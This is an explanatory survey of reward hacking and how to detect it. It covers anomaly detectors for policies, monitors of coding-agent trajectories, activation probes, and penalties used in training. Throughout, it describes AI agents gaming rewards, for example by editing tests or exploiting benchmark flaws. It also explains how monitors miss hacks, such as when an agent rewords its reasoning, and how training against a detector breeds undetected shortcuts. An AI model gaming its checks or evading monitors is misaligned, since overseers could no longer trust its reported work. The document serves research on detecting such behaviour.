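In the clearest case, a self-driving car has to join a highway from a ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small neural networks learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic a little. Larger ones learn to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If merging slows all 21 cars to 23 metres per second, the average is 23. If the car on the ramp stands still and the others drive at 25, the average is 500/21, or about 23.8. Stopping therefore earns a higher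 proxy reward, even though the passengers in the stopped car never finish their commute.

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by two to four orders of magnitude. As the networks grew, the true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies. For four of these, the drop came with an abrupt change of behaviour at a certain network size, which they call a phase transition. Such changes make it harder to monitor a series of models. In the ramp task, the small networks merge properly, so extrapolating from them would wrongly predict that the larger ones do too.

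The proxies were not absurd, either. In most of the cases they checked, proxy and true reward were positively correlated, and gaming still occurred.

Whether an agent is gaming its reward also depends on whose objective is treated as the true one. In the insulin environment, the proxy is the patient's health risk and the true reward is the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduce the risk further but give more insulin, and at $0.32 a unit the extra insulin costs more than it saves in $1,350 emergency visits. Pan and colleagues count this as misalignment from the point of view of a patient who has trouble paying, but many other patients would choose the policy with the lower health risk.

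### How Polynomaly works

In traffic control or an epidemic, the true reward may be visible only now and then, or never. Pan and colleagues therefore built a detection task, Polynomaly, in which the detector gets no rewards at all. It gets a trusted policy instead. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train policies of many sizes on one proxy reward.
2. Estimate the true reward of each policy from 5 to 32 runs, and label the policy acceptable or problematic. One of the authors did this by comparing each policy's true reward with those of the others, and left out the ambiguous cases.
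3. Pick a small or medium-sized policy with acceptable results as the trusted policy.
4. Run the unknown policy, 5 times in traffic or 32 times in the COVID simulation.
5. At every tenth step in traffic, or every step in the COVID simulation, take the state that the unknown policy has reached and compute the action probabilities of both policies in that state.
6. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
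7. Summarise the distances by their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest), and use the result as the policy's anomaly score.

One of their distances is the Hellinger distance, which for a finite set of actions is:

H(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²

In the COVID simulation a policy can tighten, keep or relax the restrictions. Suppose that on some day the unknown policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the trusted policy gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7:

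H = ½ × [(√0.7 − √0.1)² + (√0.2 − √0.2)² + (√0.1 − √0.7)²]

H = ½ × (0.271 + 0 + 0.271) = 0.271

The scale runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that never choose the same action. Many textbooks call this quantity the squared Hellinger distance and use "Hellinger distance" for its square root, which is 0.520 here. The other distance, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares each policy with the average of the two. For the same example it is 0.253, using natural logarithms.

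The table gives the AUROC for each combination of distance and summary that Pan and colleagues reported:

| Environment and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed near the merge only | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commuting time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
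| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID response, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60% in at least one row. The contrast between detectors is most striking in the COVID row, where the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence does slightly worse than chance but the range of the Hellinger distance does very well on the same policies.

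The range probably detects the large COVID policies better than the mean because they differ from the trusted policy mainly at certain moments, when they tighten restrictions before there are clear signs of infection. Suppose a policy agrees almost perfectly with the trusted one on 195 days out of 200, with a distance of 0.01, and disagrees strongly on the other five, with a distance of 0.6. Its mean distance is 0.025 and its range is 0.59. A harmless policy that differs a little every day, with a constant distance of 0.05, has a mean of 0.05 and a range of 0. Ranking by the mean would therefore wrongly make the harmless policy the more anomalous, while ranking by the range gives the correct order. This can't be the whole explanation, because a car that stands on a ramp disagrees with the trusted policy for most of the run, which should favour the mean, yet the range did better there too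 (71.4% against 55.4%).

The samples are also small, with 10 to 23 policies per subtask. The six problematic COVID policies and seven acceptable ones make only 42 pairs to rank. An AUROC of 45.2% means that 19 of these pairs were in the right order, and 88.1% means 37. A detector with random scores would rank 37 or more correctly about 1% of the time, so the 88.1% would be decent evidence if someone had chosen the range of the Hellinger distance in advance. But it is the third-best of fifteen results, and a user without labelled policies would not have known to choose that measure.

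The labels are another weak point, because they are relative. Pan and colleagues list one of their two wrongly weighted traffic rewards as causing no misalignment, yet most policies in both subtasks with such rewards are labeled "problematic".

### Why a better policy also looks anomalous

The Hellinger distance is symmetric. Swapping the two policies in the worked example still gives 0.271, so the distance doesn't measure whether the unknown policy is better or worse than the trusted one. The trusted policy is acceptable but not the best possible, and any policy that improves on it has to act differently in some situations, which raises its anomaly score.

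Mean distance from the trusted policy can even be higher for a robot that has improved than for one that games its reward. A robot that has found a faster route to the loading door may choose differently from the trusted policy at every junction. A robot that games the scanner may take the approved route and differ only at the door, where it turns round with the parcel still on board. People retrain agents to improve them, so a rule that rejects any agent that behaves differently would reject most of the successful ones.

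The distance between two policies can be large even when the difference is unimportant. For example, if one policy always passes a pillar on the left and the other always passes it on the right, their distance at the pillar is 1, the maximum.

The trusted policy can also be a poor standard for comparison. The detector uses the trusted policy's action probabilities in states that the unknown policy has reached, and some of these states may be unlike anything in the trusted policy's training. A large distance may then show only that the unknown agent has reached states outside that training.

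Developers routinely track a similar score when they train language models with reinforcement learning. This score, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the model's outputs have moved from those of the version it started from. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) object that it adds up all changes regardless of their meaning. Suppose a model writes an answer of 500 tokens (words or parts of words). A slight change of style that adds 0.05 per token raises the total by 25. One decisive token that the original model would have chosen 1% of the time, and the new model always chooses, adds only ln 100, or 4.6. The change of style thus counts more than five times as much, though it may be harmless and the single token may be what games the reward. According to Wang and colleagues, models routinely over-optimise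 their proxy rewards even when training keeps the KL divergence within strict limits.

### Comparing agents with each other

Even if a distance can't separate better from worse, it can help a person decide what to inspect. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool based on this idea for language-model agents. These agents write text, including commands that a computer carries out, and an agent's trajectory is a long transcript of reasoning, commands and outputs. Many of these agents write software, and their reward or benchmark score usually depends on automated tests, which a program can pass without doing what the user asked for.

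Hodoscope compares groups of trajectories, for example from different models on the same benchmark. It splits each trajectory into single actions, and a language model summarises each action without the details of the particular project, so that a search for a function looks the same in any codebase. The tool places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together, and uses kernel density estimation to measure how common each region of the map is in each group. It then takes the difference:

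Δ(x) = density of this group at x − average density of the other groups at x

If one kind of action makes up 8% of one model's actions but averages 1% across the other models, its region of the map stands out. A person reads a few examples from that region and decides whether anything is wrong.

This revealed a previously unreported flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite missing code. Some models had been recovering the original code. After the maintainers fixed the flaw, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 percentage points each.

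Zhong and colleagues also measured the reviewer's effort. On three collections of trajectories, a reviewer who followed the tool's suggested order reached the first confirmed case after an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. The difference was smallest on Commit0, where the shortcut was so common that a reviewer reading in random order would also find it quickly.

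They say that distinctive behaviour is often just a different legitimate strategy, so the tool leaves the verdict to a person. The opposite error, missing real exploitation, is harder to fix. If every model in the comparison exploits a flaw equally often, the densities cancel and the map does not show it.

Reading even a few actions per group takes human effort, so it is appealing to have a language model judge them instead. In one test by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 classified an exploit as a routine step until they gave it a report of the flaw. Comparison might also help language models make this judgment.

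Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (January 2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 coding trajectories, which average 26 messages each. Of these, 249 are benign. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the trajectories, with instructions to let any reward hacking emerge gradually and to avoid obvious cases. Three software engineers then reviewed them for realism and the presence of reward hacking, and accepted about 81%.

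Deshpande and colleagues tested six language models as judges of whether agents were gaming their reward, giving them either one trajectory at a time or a cluster of up to ten. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% on single trajectories and 63% on clusters, where it could compare trajectories.

The detection rate is a macro F1 score, which by the usual definition is the average of the F1 scores for hacked and benign trajectories, so these percentages are not the share of hacks that the judge caught. On this mix of trajectories, tossing a coin would score about 50%, so a single-trajectory result of 45% is very poor. A judge that never raised a false alarm would score 45% if it caught about 12% of the hacks, and 63% if it caught about 35%. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single trajectories but missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it could compare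 ten trajectories.

Judges often cleared a trajectory because the user had accepted the result or because the agent had been open about its shortcut. They also mistook hacks that produced poor-quality solutions for bad engineering. They were fairly good at identifying hacks that interfere mechanically with the tests, but much worse when the verdict depended on what the user really wanted.

All the judges also named the type of hack more accurately as the share of benign trajectories in the cluster rose from 25% to 90%. Reinforcement learning makes successful behaviour more common, so a shortcut that starts in one attempt out of ten may end up in most of them. Judges used to monitor training would then have fewer benign trajectories for comparison, and would probably identify the hack less accurately as it spread.

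### What a transcript leaves out

Other tests of language-model judges have given results from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. The best come from Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*. In April 2026 they released 3,632 trajectories in which one of three leading models had gamed a task, along with 2,352 legitimate solutions. The tasks came from 331 benchmark environments in which an agent works through a computer's command line. GPT-5.4 gave every trajectory a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Bercovich and colleagues repeated the test after rewording the agent's reasoning in the hacked trajectories, and again after removing it:

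| Version of the hacked trajectories | AUROC | Hacks detected at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning reworded to remove mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and outputs only | 0.92 | 44% |

The AUROC barely changes, but the share of hacks detected at a usable threshold falls by almost half. If 10 of 1,000 runs were hacks, the judge given only actions and outputs would correctly flag about 4 of them and wrongly flag about 50 other runs.

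Even the lower figures may be optimistic, because the researchers instructed the agent in each task to look for ways to pass without solving it as intended. The drop after rewording shows how much the judge relied on what the agent wrote about its plans. An agent following instructions has no need to hide those plans, but one that starts gaming without an instruction may write less about them.

The comparison is also flawed. The legitimate solutions have the same average suspicion score, 0.1777, in all three tests, so Bercovich and colleagues seem to have scored them only once, with their reasoning included. The last test would then compare hacks without their reasoning to legitimate solutions that still had theirs. Removing the reasoning from the legitimate solutions too might have raised or lowered their scores.

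In *BenchShield* (September 2026), Zheng, Di and colleagues got the opposite result. They started from more than 31,000 public runs of agents on three benchmarks, and people examined 456 of these closely enough to settle what had happened. In one experiment, the researchers gave a language model the task, the trajectory and the final score, and asked whether the run involved reward hacking. The model was right 36.4% of the time. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs as hacks.

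The experiment is small. Zheng and colleagues describe the sample as 40 hacking and non-hacking trajectories, though the error rates fit 40 of each kind better than 40 in total. They conclude that a trajectory alone doesn't carry enough signal, but a judge with no signal would be right about half the time on an even mix, and this one did clearly worse. The trajectories more probably contained misleading cues, perhaps because the cases that needed close examination were the ones that looked deceptive. If so, the 36.4% result is weak evidence of how a judge would do on ordinary runs.

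A transcript can mislead. Two runs may submit equally correct output and get the same score, though only one of the agents did the work. An agent may also try something forbidden, abandon the attempt, and then solve the task properly. The transcript contains the attempt, but the record of whether it affected the score is in the system that runs the test.

BenchShield collects that evidence. It records what the agent could access, which of its files were used in scoring, and where the reward came from, then checks these events against a model of how an evaluation should proceed. Language models then assess what these records can't show, such as whether the submitted work does what the task intended. In a test of 144 runs, the system gave a verdict on 126 and was right on 121 of them, or 96%. It abstained on the other 18, and counting those as failures lowers its accuracy to 84%.

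Of the 144 runs, 34 were official solutions under strict settings, and the system judged all of them correctly. Another 50 were harder honest runs, on tasks with a known weakness that the agent did not use. The system wrongly flagged 3 of these as exploits and reached no verdict on 10. The remaining 60 were deliberate exploits, and the system certified none of them as clean.

The studies used different trajectories, evidence and measures, so their figures can't rank the judges:

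| Study | Trajectories | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | Written by a language model, with subtle hacks | One transcript | Macro F1 of 45% |
| Deshpande and colleagues | The same | Several transcripts to compare | Macro F1 of 63% |
| Bercovich and colleagues | Real runs, with hacks that the researchers had asked for | One transcript, with reasoning | AUROC of 0.97 |
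| Bercovich and colleagues | The same | One transcript, with actions and outputs only for the hacks | AUROC of 0.92 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Runs that people had examined individually | One transcript and its score | 36.4% correct |
| Zheng and colleagues | Replayed exploits, guided honest runs and official solutions | Records from the test system, with audits by language models | 96% of verdicts correct |

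Comparisons within each study are more useful. Adding honest examples improved detection in TRACE, and removing the agent's reasoning worsened it in Terminal Wrench. The two BenchShield results come from different sets of runs, so the 60-point gap between them does not show exactly how much the extra records contribute, but the gap is so large that the records probably contribute a lot.

### Signals inside the model

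A monitor with access to the agent's neural network can read the activations that produce the transcript. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (October 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model that had up to three turns at each programming problem. They collected 173,561 trajectories and used GPT-5.4 to check most of them for signs of a shortcut.

Their monitor applies simple classifiers to activations the model already computes while writing code. One classifier scores every token and averages the eight highest scores, so that a brief shortcut is not averaged out by hundreds of ordinary tokens. The complete monitor also uses a few features of the finished files and takes 8 milliseconds to run.

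Jiang and colleagues computed a separate AUROC for each programming problem and averaged the results, which came to 0.997. This matters because some problems are easier to game than others, so a monitor could do well on a pooled test just by identifying those problems, without detecting any hacks.

An agent may attempt a shortcut and still fail the tests. If a monitor's training labels count only successful exploits, this failed attempt is labelled as good behaviour. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained on such labels ranked shortcut attempts with an AUROC of only 0.133 to 0.650. Monitors trained to recognise any attempt, successful or not, reached 0.962 to 0.998.

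The figure of 0.997 needs some care because 98.2% of the shortcuts in that part of the test data involved a change to the tests, which a plain comparison of files can detect. GPT-5.4 also had such a comparison when it labelled the data, so the monitor's file features overlap with the evidence used to assign the labels it predicts. The monitor was trained on 26,329 labelled shortcuts, so it is a classifier for known kinds of gaming in one small model, and its score doesn't measure how well it would detect a new kind. Jiang and colleagues also used the monitor to penalize the agent during training, when the agent can adapt to it.

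Anomaly detection on a model's internals doesn't need labelled examples of shortcuts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) treats a set of trusted examples as normal and measures how far they account for the model's output on a new input. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's output depends on particular examples. If the trusted examples have little influence on an output, some other mechanism may have produced it. The idea resembles Polynomaly's, but uses trusted data instead of a trusted policy.

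The method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on. It worked even where attackers had disguised the backdoor from detectors that read activations. However, the main experiments concern backdoors, and the results may not carry over to reward gaming. Someone implants a backdoor on purpose, and it may well use its own mechanism. But a coding agent that games its tests reads files, edits them and runs programs, as it does in honest work, so trusted examples may fully account for its actions.

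### Is classical anomaly detection insufficient?

In their survey, Wang and colleagues call classical anomaly detection "inherently insufficient" for catching reward hacking in modern language models. By "classical" they mean methods that count how often an agent visits each state or check its behaviour against fixed rules. They argue that gaming has moved from visible quirks to strategies inside the model, so detectors now have to analyse meaning and internal activations. They cite no experiment that tests the claim directly.

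It is surely right about visit counts, since the robot at the scanner visits the same few states thousands of times. There is also some evidence from language-model agents. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) tried to find anomalous trajectories with standard outlier detectors, including an isolation forest. The researchers converted each step of a trajectory into a vector, averaged the vectors, and looked for unusual averages. This failed, with F1 scores below 0.70, while a model trained to judge whether a trajectory matches its task reached about 0.82. But the paper attributes the failure to the averaging. If one step in 26 is off by 10 units, the average moves by only 0.4. That is a fault in the input, so the same detectors might do better if the steps were kept separate.

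The anomalies in such studies are often not reward hacking, either. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define three types in *TrajAD*: failing at the task, wasting steps, and carrying on when the task is impossible or already finished. They made about 32,000 examples by inserting errors into good trajectories and having a language model continue from there. General-purpose models struggled to detect the errors and to find the step where each began. A small model trained on the examples did better at both. Finding where an error began lets the agent go back to the last good step and try again. But an agent that games its reward may succeed by every available measure, take fewer steps than an honest one, and stop at the right moment, so it could fit none of the three types.

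Hodoscope is the best counterexample to the survey's claim. It uses kernel density estimation, which is among the most classical anomaly detection methods, and it led people to an unreported flaw in Commit0. It departed from classical practice in its input, because a language model first summarised each action by its purpose, and in its standard of normal, which came from other agents. Several of the newer methods that the survey recommends are also anomaly detectors. One looks for outliers in a compressed representation inside the reward model, the network that scores outputs during training. Another detects a sharp drop in the size of the activations in the agent's final layer.

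So the claim holds for detectors that measure only how rare a state is, but it is too strong for anomaly detection in general. An anomaly score cannot establish that an agent is gaming its reward, because that also depends on what the designers wanted, but it can narrow down the cases a person has to read.

Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a fixed collection of known hacks encourages developers to tune their detectors to old exploits and miss new ones, which is a good reason to keep looking for anomalies. Classifiers trained on labelled shortcuts are the most vulnerable to this problem, and unsupervised comparison can supply them with new examples. When Zhong and colleagues added descriptions of the behaviours they had found with Hodoscope to the instructions for weaker language-model judges, the judges' AUROC rose by up to 6.5 percentage points.

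## Using anomaly scores as rewards or penalties in training

A detector can also shape the agent it monitors, if designers build its anomaly score into the reward. Suppose an agent must choose between two options, and a detector estimates how uncertain the outcome of each one is:

| Option | Reward | Uncertainty | Reward minus 2 × uncertainty | Reward plus 1 × uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
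| B | 6 | 0.5 | 5 | 6.5 |

The agent prefers A by 4 points on reward alone. The bonus widens that lead to 7.5 points. The penalty makes the agent prefer B, but only if the penalty weight λ (lambda) exceeds about 1.14.

Adding a bonus for high anomaly scores suits training in a simulator, where a bad result does no damage. A penalty is more suitable when the agent can't safely try an unfamiliar action to find out what it does.

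### A bonus for novelty

Trying random actions works badly when rewards are rare. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between some rewards. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, added a bonus for unfamiliar observations. Random network distillation (RND) is the method that Müller and colleagues later suggested reusing for anomaly detection. It works as follows:

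1. Create a "target" network with random weights, and never train it. It converts each observation x into a list of numbers f(x), which have no particular meaning.
2. Create a second network, the predictor f̂.
3. While the agent plays, train the predictor to reproduce the target's output on the observations the agent meets.
4. Use the predictor's error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², as the bonus.
5. Rescale the bonus by a running estimate of its typical size, and add it to the game's own reward.

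The error is a rough measure of how often the agent has seen something similar. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits by training a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as that digit became more common in the mixture.

Random network distillation (RND) gives an agent a bonus for errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network, whereas a dynamics model predicts what happens next in the game. A dynamics model's error stays high wherever the outcome is random. An agent that earns a bonus for such errors could sit in front of a television showing static and collect the bonus forever, a thought experiment known as the "noisy TV" problem. RND avoids this problem because the target network always gives the same output for the same observation, so the predictor can eventually learn it.

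Burda and colleagues compared the two bonuses on six games in which rewards are hard to find. The table gives average final scores:

| Game | No bonus | Bonus for dynamics error | RND bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
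| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the dynamics bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, an example of the noisy-TV problem. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so a model could never predict whether a step near the doorway would take the agent through, and the agent kept earning the bonus there.

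RND made a big difference in three games and little or none in the others. Burda and colleagues explain that it handles the consequences of short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans over long periods. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on doors that are easier to find, and the agent rarely did this.

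Once the agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it also often kept doing dangerous things, such as jumping over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such states are hard to reach and therefore stay rare in the agent's experience. This is harmless in a game, but a robot with the same bonus for rare states might linger at the top of a staircase.

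The bonus also fades as the predictor improves. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as one of RND's two serious drawbacks, along with the need to initialise the random network properly. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution. The paper's analysis assumes that these distributions are independent for different states, but it acknowledges that this may not hold for similar states.

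Anyone who uses RND as a detector after deployment should stop training the predictor, or the anomaly score of a lasting fault will soon fall. Another limitation is that RND scores each observation separately, so it would miss the car with weak brakes, whose individual speeds all look normal.

### A penalty for leaving the data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and can't interact with the environment. One approach is to fit a dynamics model to the records and train the policy on transitions the model simulates. The policy can then learn to exploit the model's errors. If the records contain no fast turns on a wet floor, the model may wrongly predict that a robot can corner there at full speed, and the policy will learn to do so.

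Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtracted an uncertainty penalty from the reward r that the model predicts:

penalised reward = r − λu

Their dynamics model is a probabilistic ensemble like PEDM's, and the uncertainty u is the widest spread that any of its networks predicts.

If u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, the penalty ensures that a policy's return in the penalised model doesn't exceed its return in the real world. Training in that model therefore raises a guaranteed minimum on the policy's real return. The learned policy then does at least as well as the policy that recorded the data, minus an allowance for the model's uncertainty about the states and actions that the recording policy visits.

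However, the guarantee requires a very large penalty coefficient λ. Under the mildest assumption that Yu and colleagues consider, λ equals γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, λ is 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.99, almost the largest reward possible in one step. In practice they chose λ by tuning, and they acknowledge that their uncertainty estimate u may underestimate the true error.

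MOPO averaged 36.7 on twelve sets of recorded data from three simulated walking and running robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. The unpenalised algorithm on which it is based averaged 23.5, and MOPO did better on eleven of the twelve sets. The exception was a data set for a hopping robot, half of which came from a fully trained policy. On that set, simple imitation of the data scored 111.9, the unpenalised algorithm 56.0 and MOPO 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) states that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance even when the data contain it.

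The penalty still allows new behaviour. In another test, the records came from a simulated animal learning to run, and Yu and colleagues changed the reward to encourage jumping as well. MOPO's average return was 4,017, more than twice that of the best recorded episode (1,809). Without the penalty, the algorithm reached 2,971 and its results varied far more between runs.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) applies a threshold to its anomaly score, whereas MOPO uses its score directly as a penalty. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues trained four dynamics models and measured the largest disagreement between any two of them, which can also serve as a detector after deployment. If the disagreement exceeds the threshold, the simulated episode moves to a "HALT" state, which the agent can't leave and where it receives a large negative reward. With a threshold of 3 in the example above,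 option A would end the episode however high its reward. Yu and colleagues point out that MOPO's softer penalty has the advantage of letting an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground.

On the same twelve data sets, MOReL averaged 64.4, well above MOPO, and it scored 108.7 on the hopping robot's half-expert data. The two methods also train their policies with different algorithms, so these results don't prove that a hard cut-off is better. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the penalty and the cut-off as separate parts that a designer can combine.

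Neither method can make up for poor data. MOReL's four-legged robot had an average return of 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy, but only 1,001 with the same amount of data from an untrained one.

### Outliers in a reward model

The same danger arises when the reward comes from a learned model. To train a chatbot, developers collect pairs of responses and ask people which they prefer. A reward model learns to predict these preferences, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If people happened to prefer longer answers, the reward model may have learned to reward length, and the chatbot will learn to write needlessly long answers.

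Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to remove such irrelevant features. Their reward model compresses each response into a short code and computes the reward from the code alone. Training maximises

I(code; preference) − β × I(response; code | preference)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term keeps whatever helps to predict the preference. The second discourages the code from storing anything else about the response, and β sets the balance.

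Miao and colleagues used a simulation to test whether this reduces reward hacking. They replaced the human judges with a larger reward model, which supplied the training preferences. They could then compare the score the chatbot was maximising with the larger model's "gold" score. With an ordinary reward model, the chatbot's score kept rising late in training while the gold score fell. With InfoRM, both scores rose, even when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong.

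The codes were also useful for anomaly detection. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify responses that were excessively cautious, off the point or repetitive. The codes for most of these responses lay far from the codes for responses the chatbot gave before reinforcement learning. They found no such clear link in reward models without the compression step.

The Cluster Separation Index is a warning signal computed from a chatbot's responses during training. It groups the current responses into clusters, multiplies the number of responses in each cluster by the distance from the cluster's centre to the nearest earlier response, and adds up the results. If 90 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.5 and the other 10 form one at a distance of 20, the index is 45 + 200 = 245, mostly from the ten strange responses. In one training run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped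 between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

In the 2024 work, the index helped people choose settings and decide when to stop training. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, went further and made the distance a penalty:

penalised reward = reward − λ × (Mahalanobis distance of the code from the earlier responses)

They tested the penalty on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. GPT-4 compared the responses, and these are its verdicts for one of the models, Llama 2:

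| InfoRM with the distance penalty, compared with | Type of request | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM alone | Helpfulness | 28.2% | 47.6% | 24.2% |
| InfoRM alone | Harmlessness | 39.2% | 44.5% | 16.3% |
| InfoRM with a KL penalty | Helpfulness | 57.0% | 30.0% | 13.0% |
| InfoRM with a KL penalty | Harmlessness | 30.0% | 45.8% | 24.2% |

Adding the distance penalty to InfoRM helped mainly with harmlessness, where InfoRM alone still left some reward hacking. The penalty's big advantage over the usual KL penalty was on helpfulness. Miao and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty restricting the probability of every token, while theirs lets the wording change as long as the code stays in the normal range. As in the 2024 study, the win rates depend on how the researchers phrase the request for GPT-4's verdict.

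### Keeping visits close to a base policy

Two policies can also differ in the states they visit, even when their action probabilities are the same in almost every state. For example, if two policies differ only in which way a robot turns at one junction, the robot may spend the rest of its trip in a different aisle under each policy.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalise differences in visits. Their reference is a base policy, which plays much the same role as the trusted policy in Polynomaly. A policy's occupancy measure μ gives the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps discounted. The penalty uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the new policy's visits and those of the base policy:

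χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1

Suppose the warehouse robot spends 1% of its time at the scanner under the base policy. If it instead spends 2% of its time there and otherwise behaves the same, χ² is about 0.01. If it games its reward and spends 60% of its time there, χ² is 0.6²/0.01 + 0.4²/0.99 − 1, or about 35.

Laidlaw and colleagues pair this penalty with a definition of reward hacking. A reasonable proxy must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. In traffic, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes under ordinary human driving, but this correlation fails when a car learns to block the ramp.

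They prove that the penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. With r for the correlation, and each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, the bound has the form

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

If r = 0.8, a policy that gains 1.8 in proxy reward with a χ² of 4 must gain at least (1.8 − 1.2) / 0.8 = 0.75 in true reward. One that gains 3 with a χ² of 36 has a lower bound of (3 − 3.6) / 0.8 = −0.75, so it scores higher on the proxy but may be worse than the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, gives the strength of the penalty as the standard deviation of the proxy times √(1 − r²), so a perfect proxy (r = 1) would need no penalty.

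Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on chatbot training and on simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control. In all four, training on the proxy alone gave a lower true reward than the base policy, while adding the visit-based penalty gave a higher one. In some environments, penalties on action probabilities were hard to tune because they either failed to prevent reward hacking or left little room for improvement. The χ² version was less sensitive to the choice of weight than a KL version and often gave a higher true reward.

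Designers need to know r to get the guarantee, but r depends on the true reward, which they could not write down. They could estimate r by having people rate a sample of the base policy's behaviour. Like Polynomaly's distances, the penalty also counts against a policy that differs from the base policy because it is better.

### The problem of training against a detector

Once a detector's score is part of the reward, it becomes another proxy for good behaviour. The policy can reduce its penalty either by behaving better or by switching to bad behaviour that the detector scores as normal, and training reinforces both equally.

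A falling alarm rate can be misleading. Suppose 90% of an agent's attempts are honest, 9.5% use shortcuts that the detector flags, and 0.5% use shortcuts that it misses. Suppose also that, relative to honest attempts, missed shortcuts double and flagged ones halve in each round of training. After ten rounds, 85% of the attempts are missed shortcuts, but the alarm rate has dropped from 9.5% to almost zero, so someone who watched only the alarms would think training had solved the problem.

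The agent that shuttled between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge is a real example, except that it was rewarded for prediction error rather than penalized. Its designers wanted it to explore, but it found a way to get the error without exploring. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that policies and their evaluators often end up with the same blind spots when they adapt to each other.

The objection is serious, but it does not always rule out using anomaly scores this way, and MOReL provides the best evidence against it. Kidambi and colleagues trained policies for thousands of simulated steps with a penalty based on the ensemble's disagreement, then measured the true return in the environment. Performance often collapsed after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement without the penalty, but learning stayed stable with it, and the return in the pessimistic model never greatly exceeded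 the true one. A policy could exploit this detector only by finding places where all four models make the same mistake. Such places may be hard to find when the models predict a simulated robot's motion, and much easier to find when reward models predict human preferences.

The simplest reply to the objection is to keep the detector out of the reward and use it only for evaluation, as Miao and colleagues did with their index in 2024. The policy then gets no direct reward for a low score. A developer who runs training twenty times and keeps the run with the lowest index still selects for whatever the index misses, but this selection is far weaker than thousands of updates aimed at the score. The drawback is that evaluation can only stop a bad run, not improve it, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their index responds with some delay.

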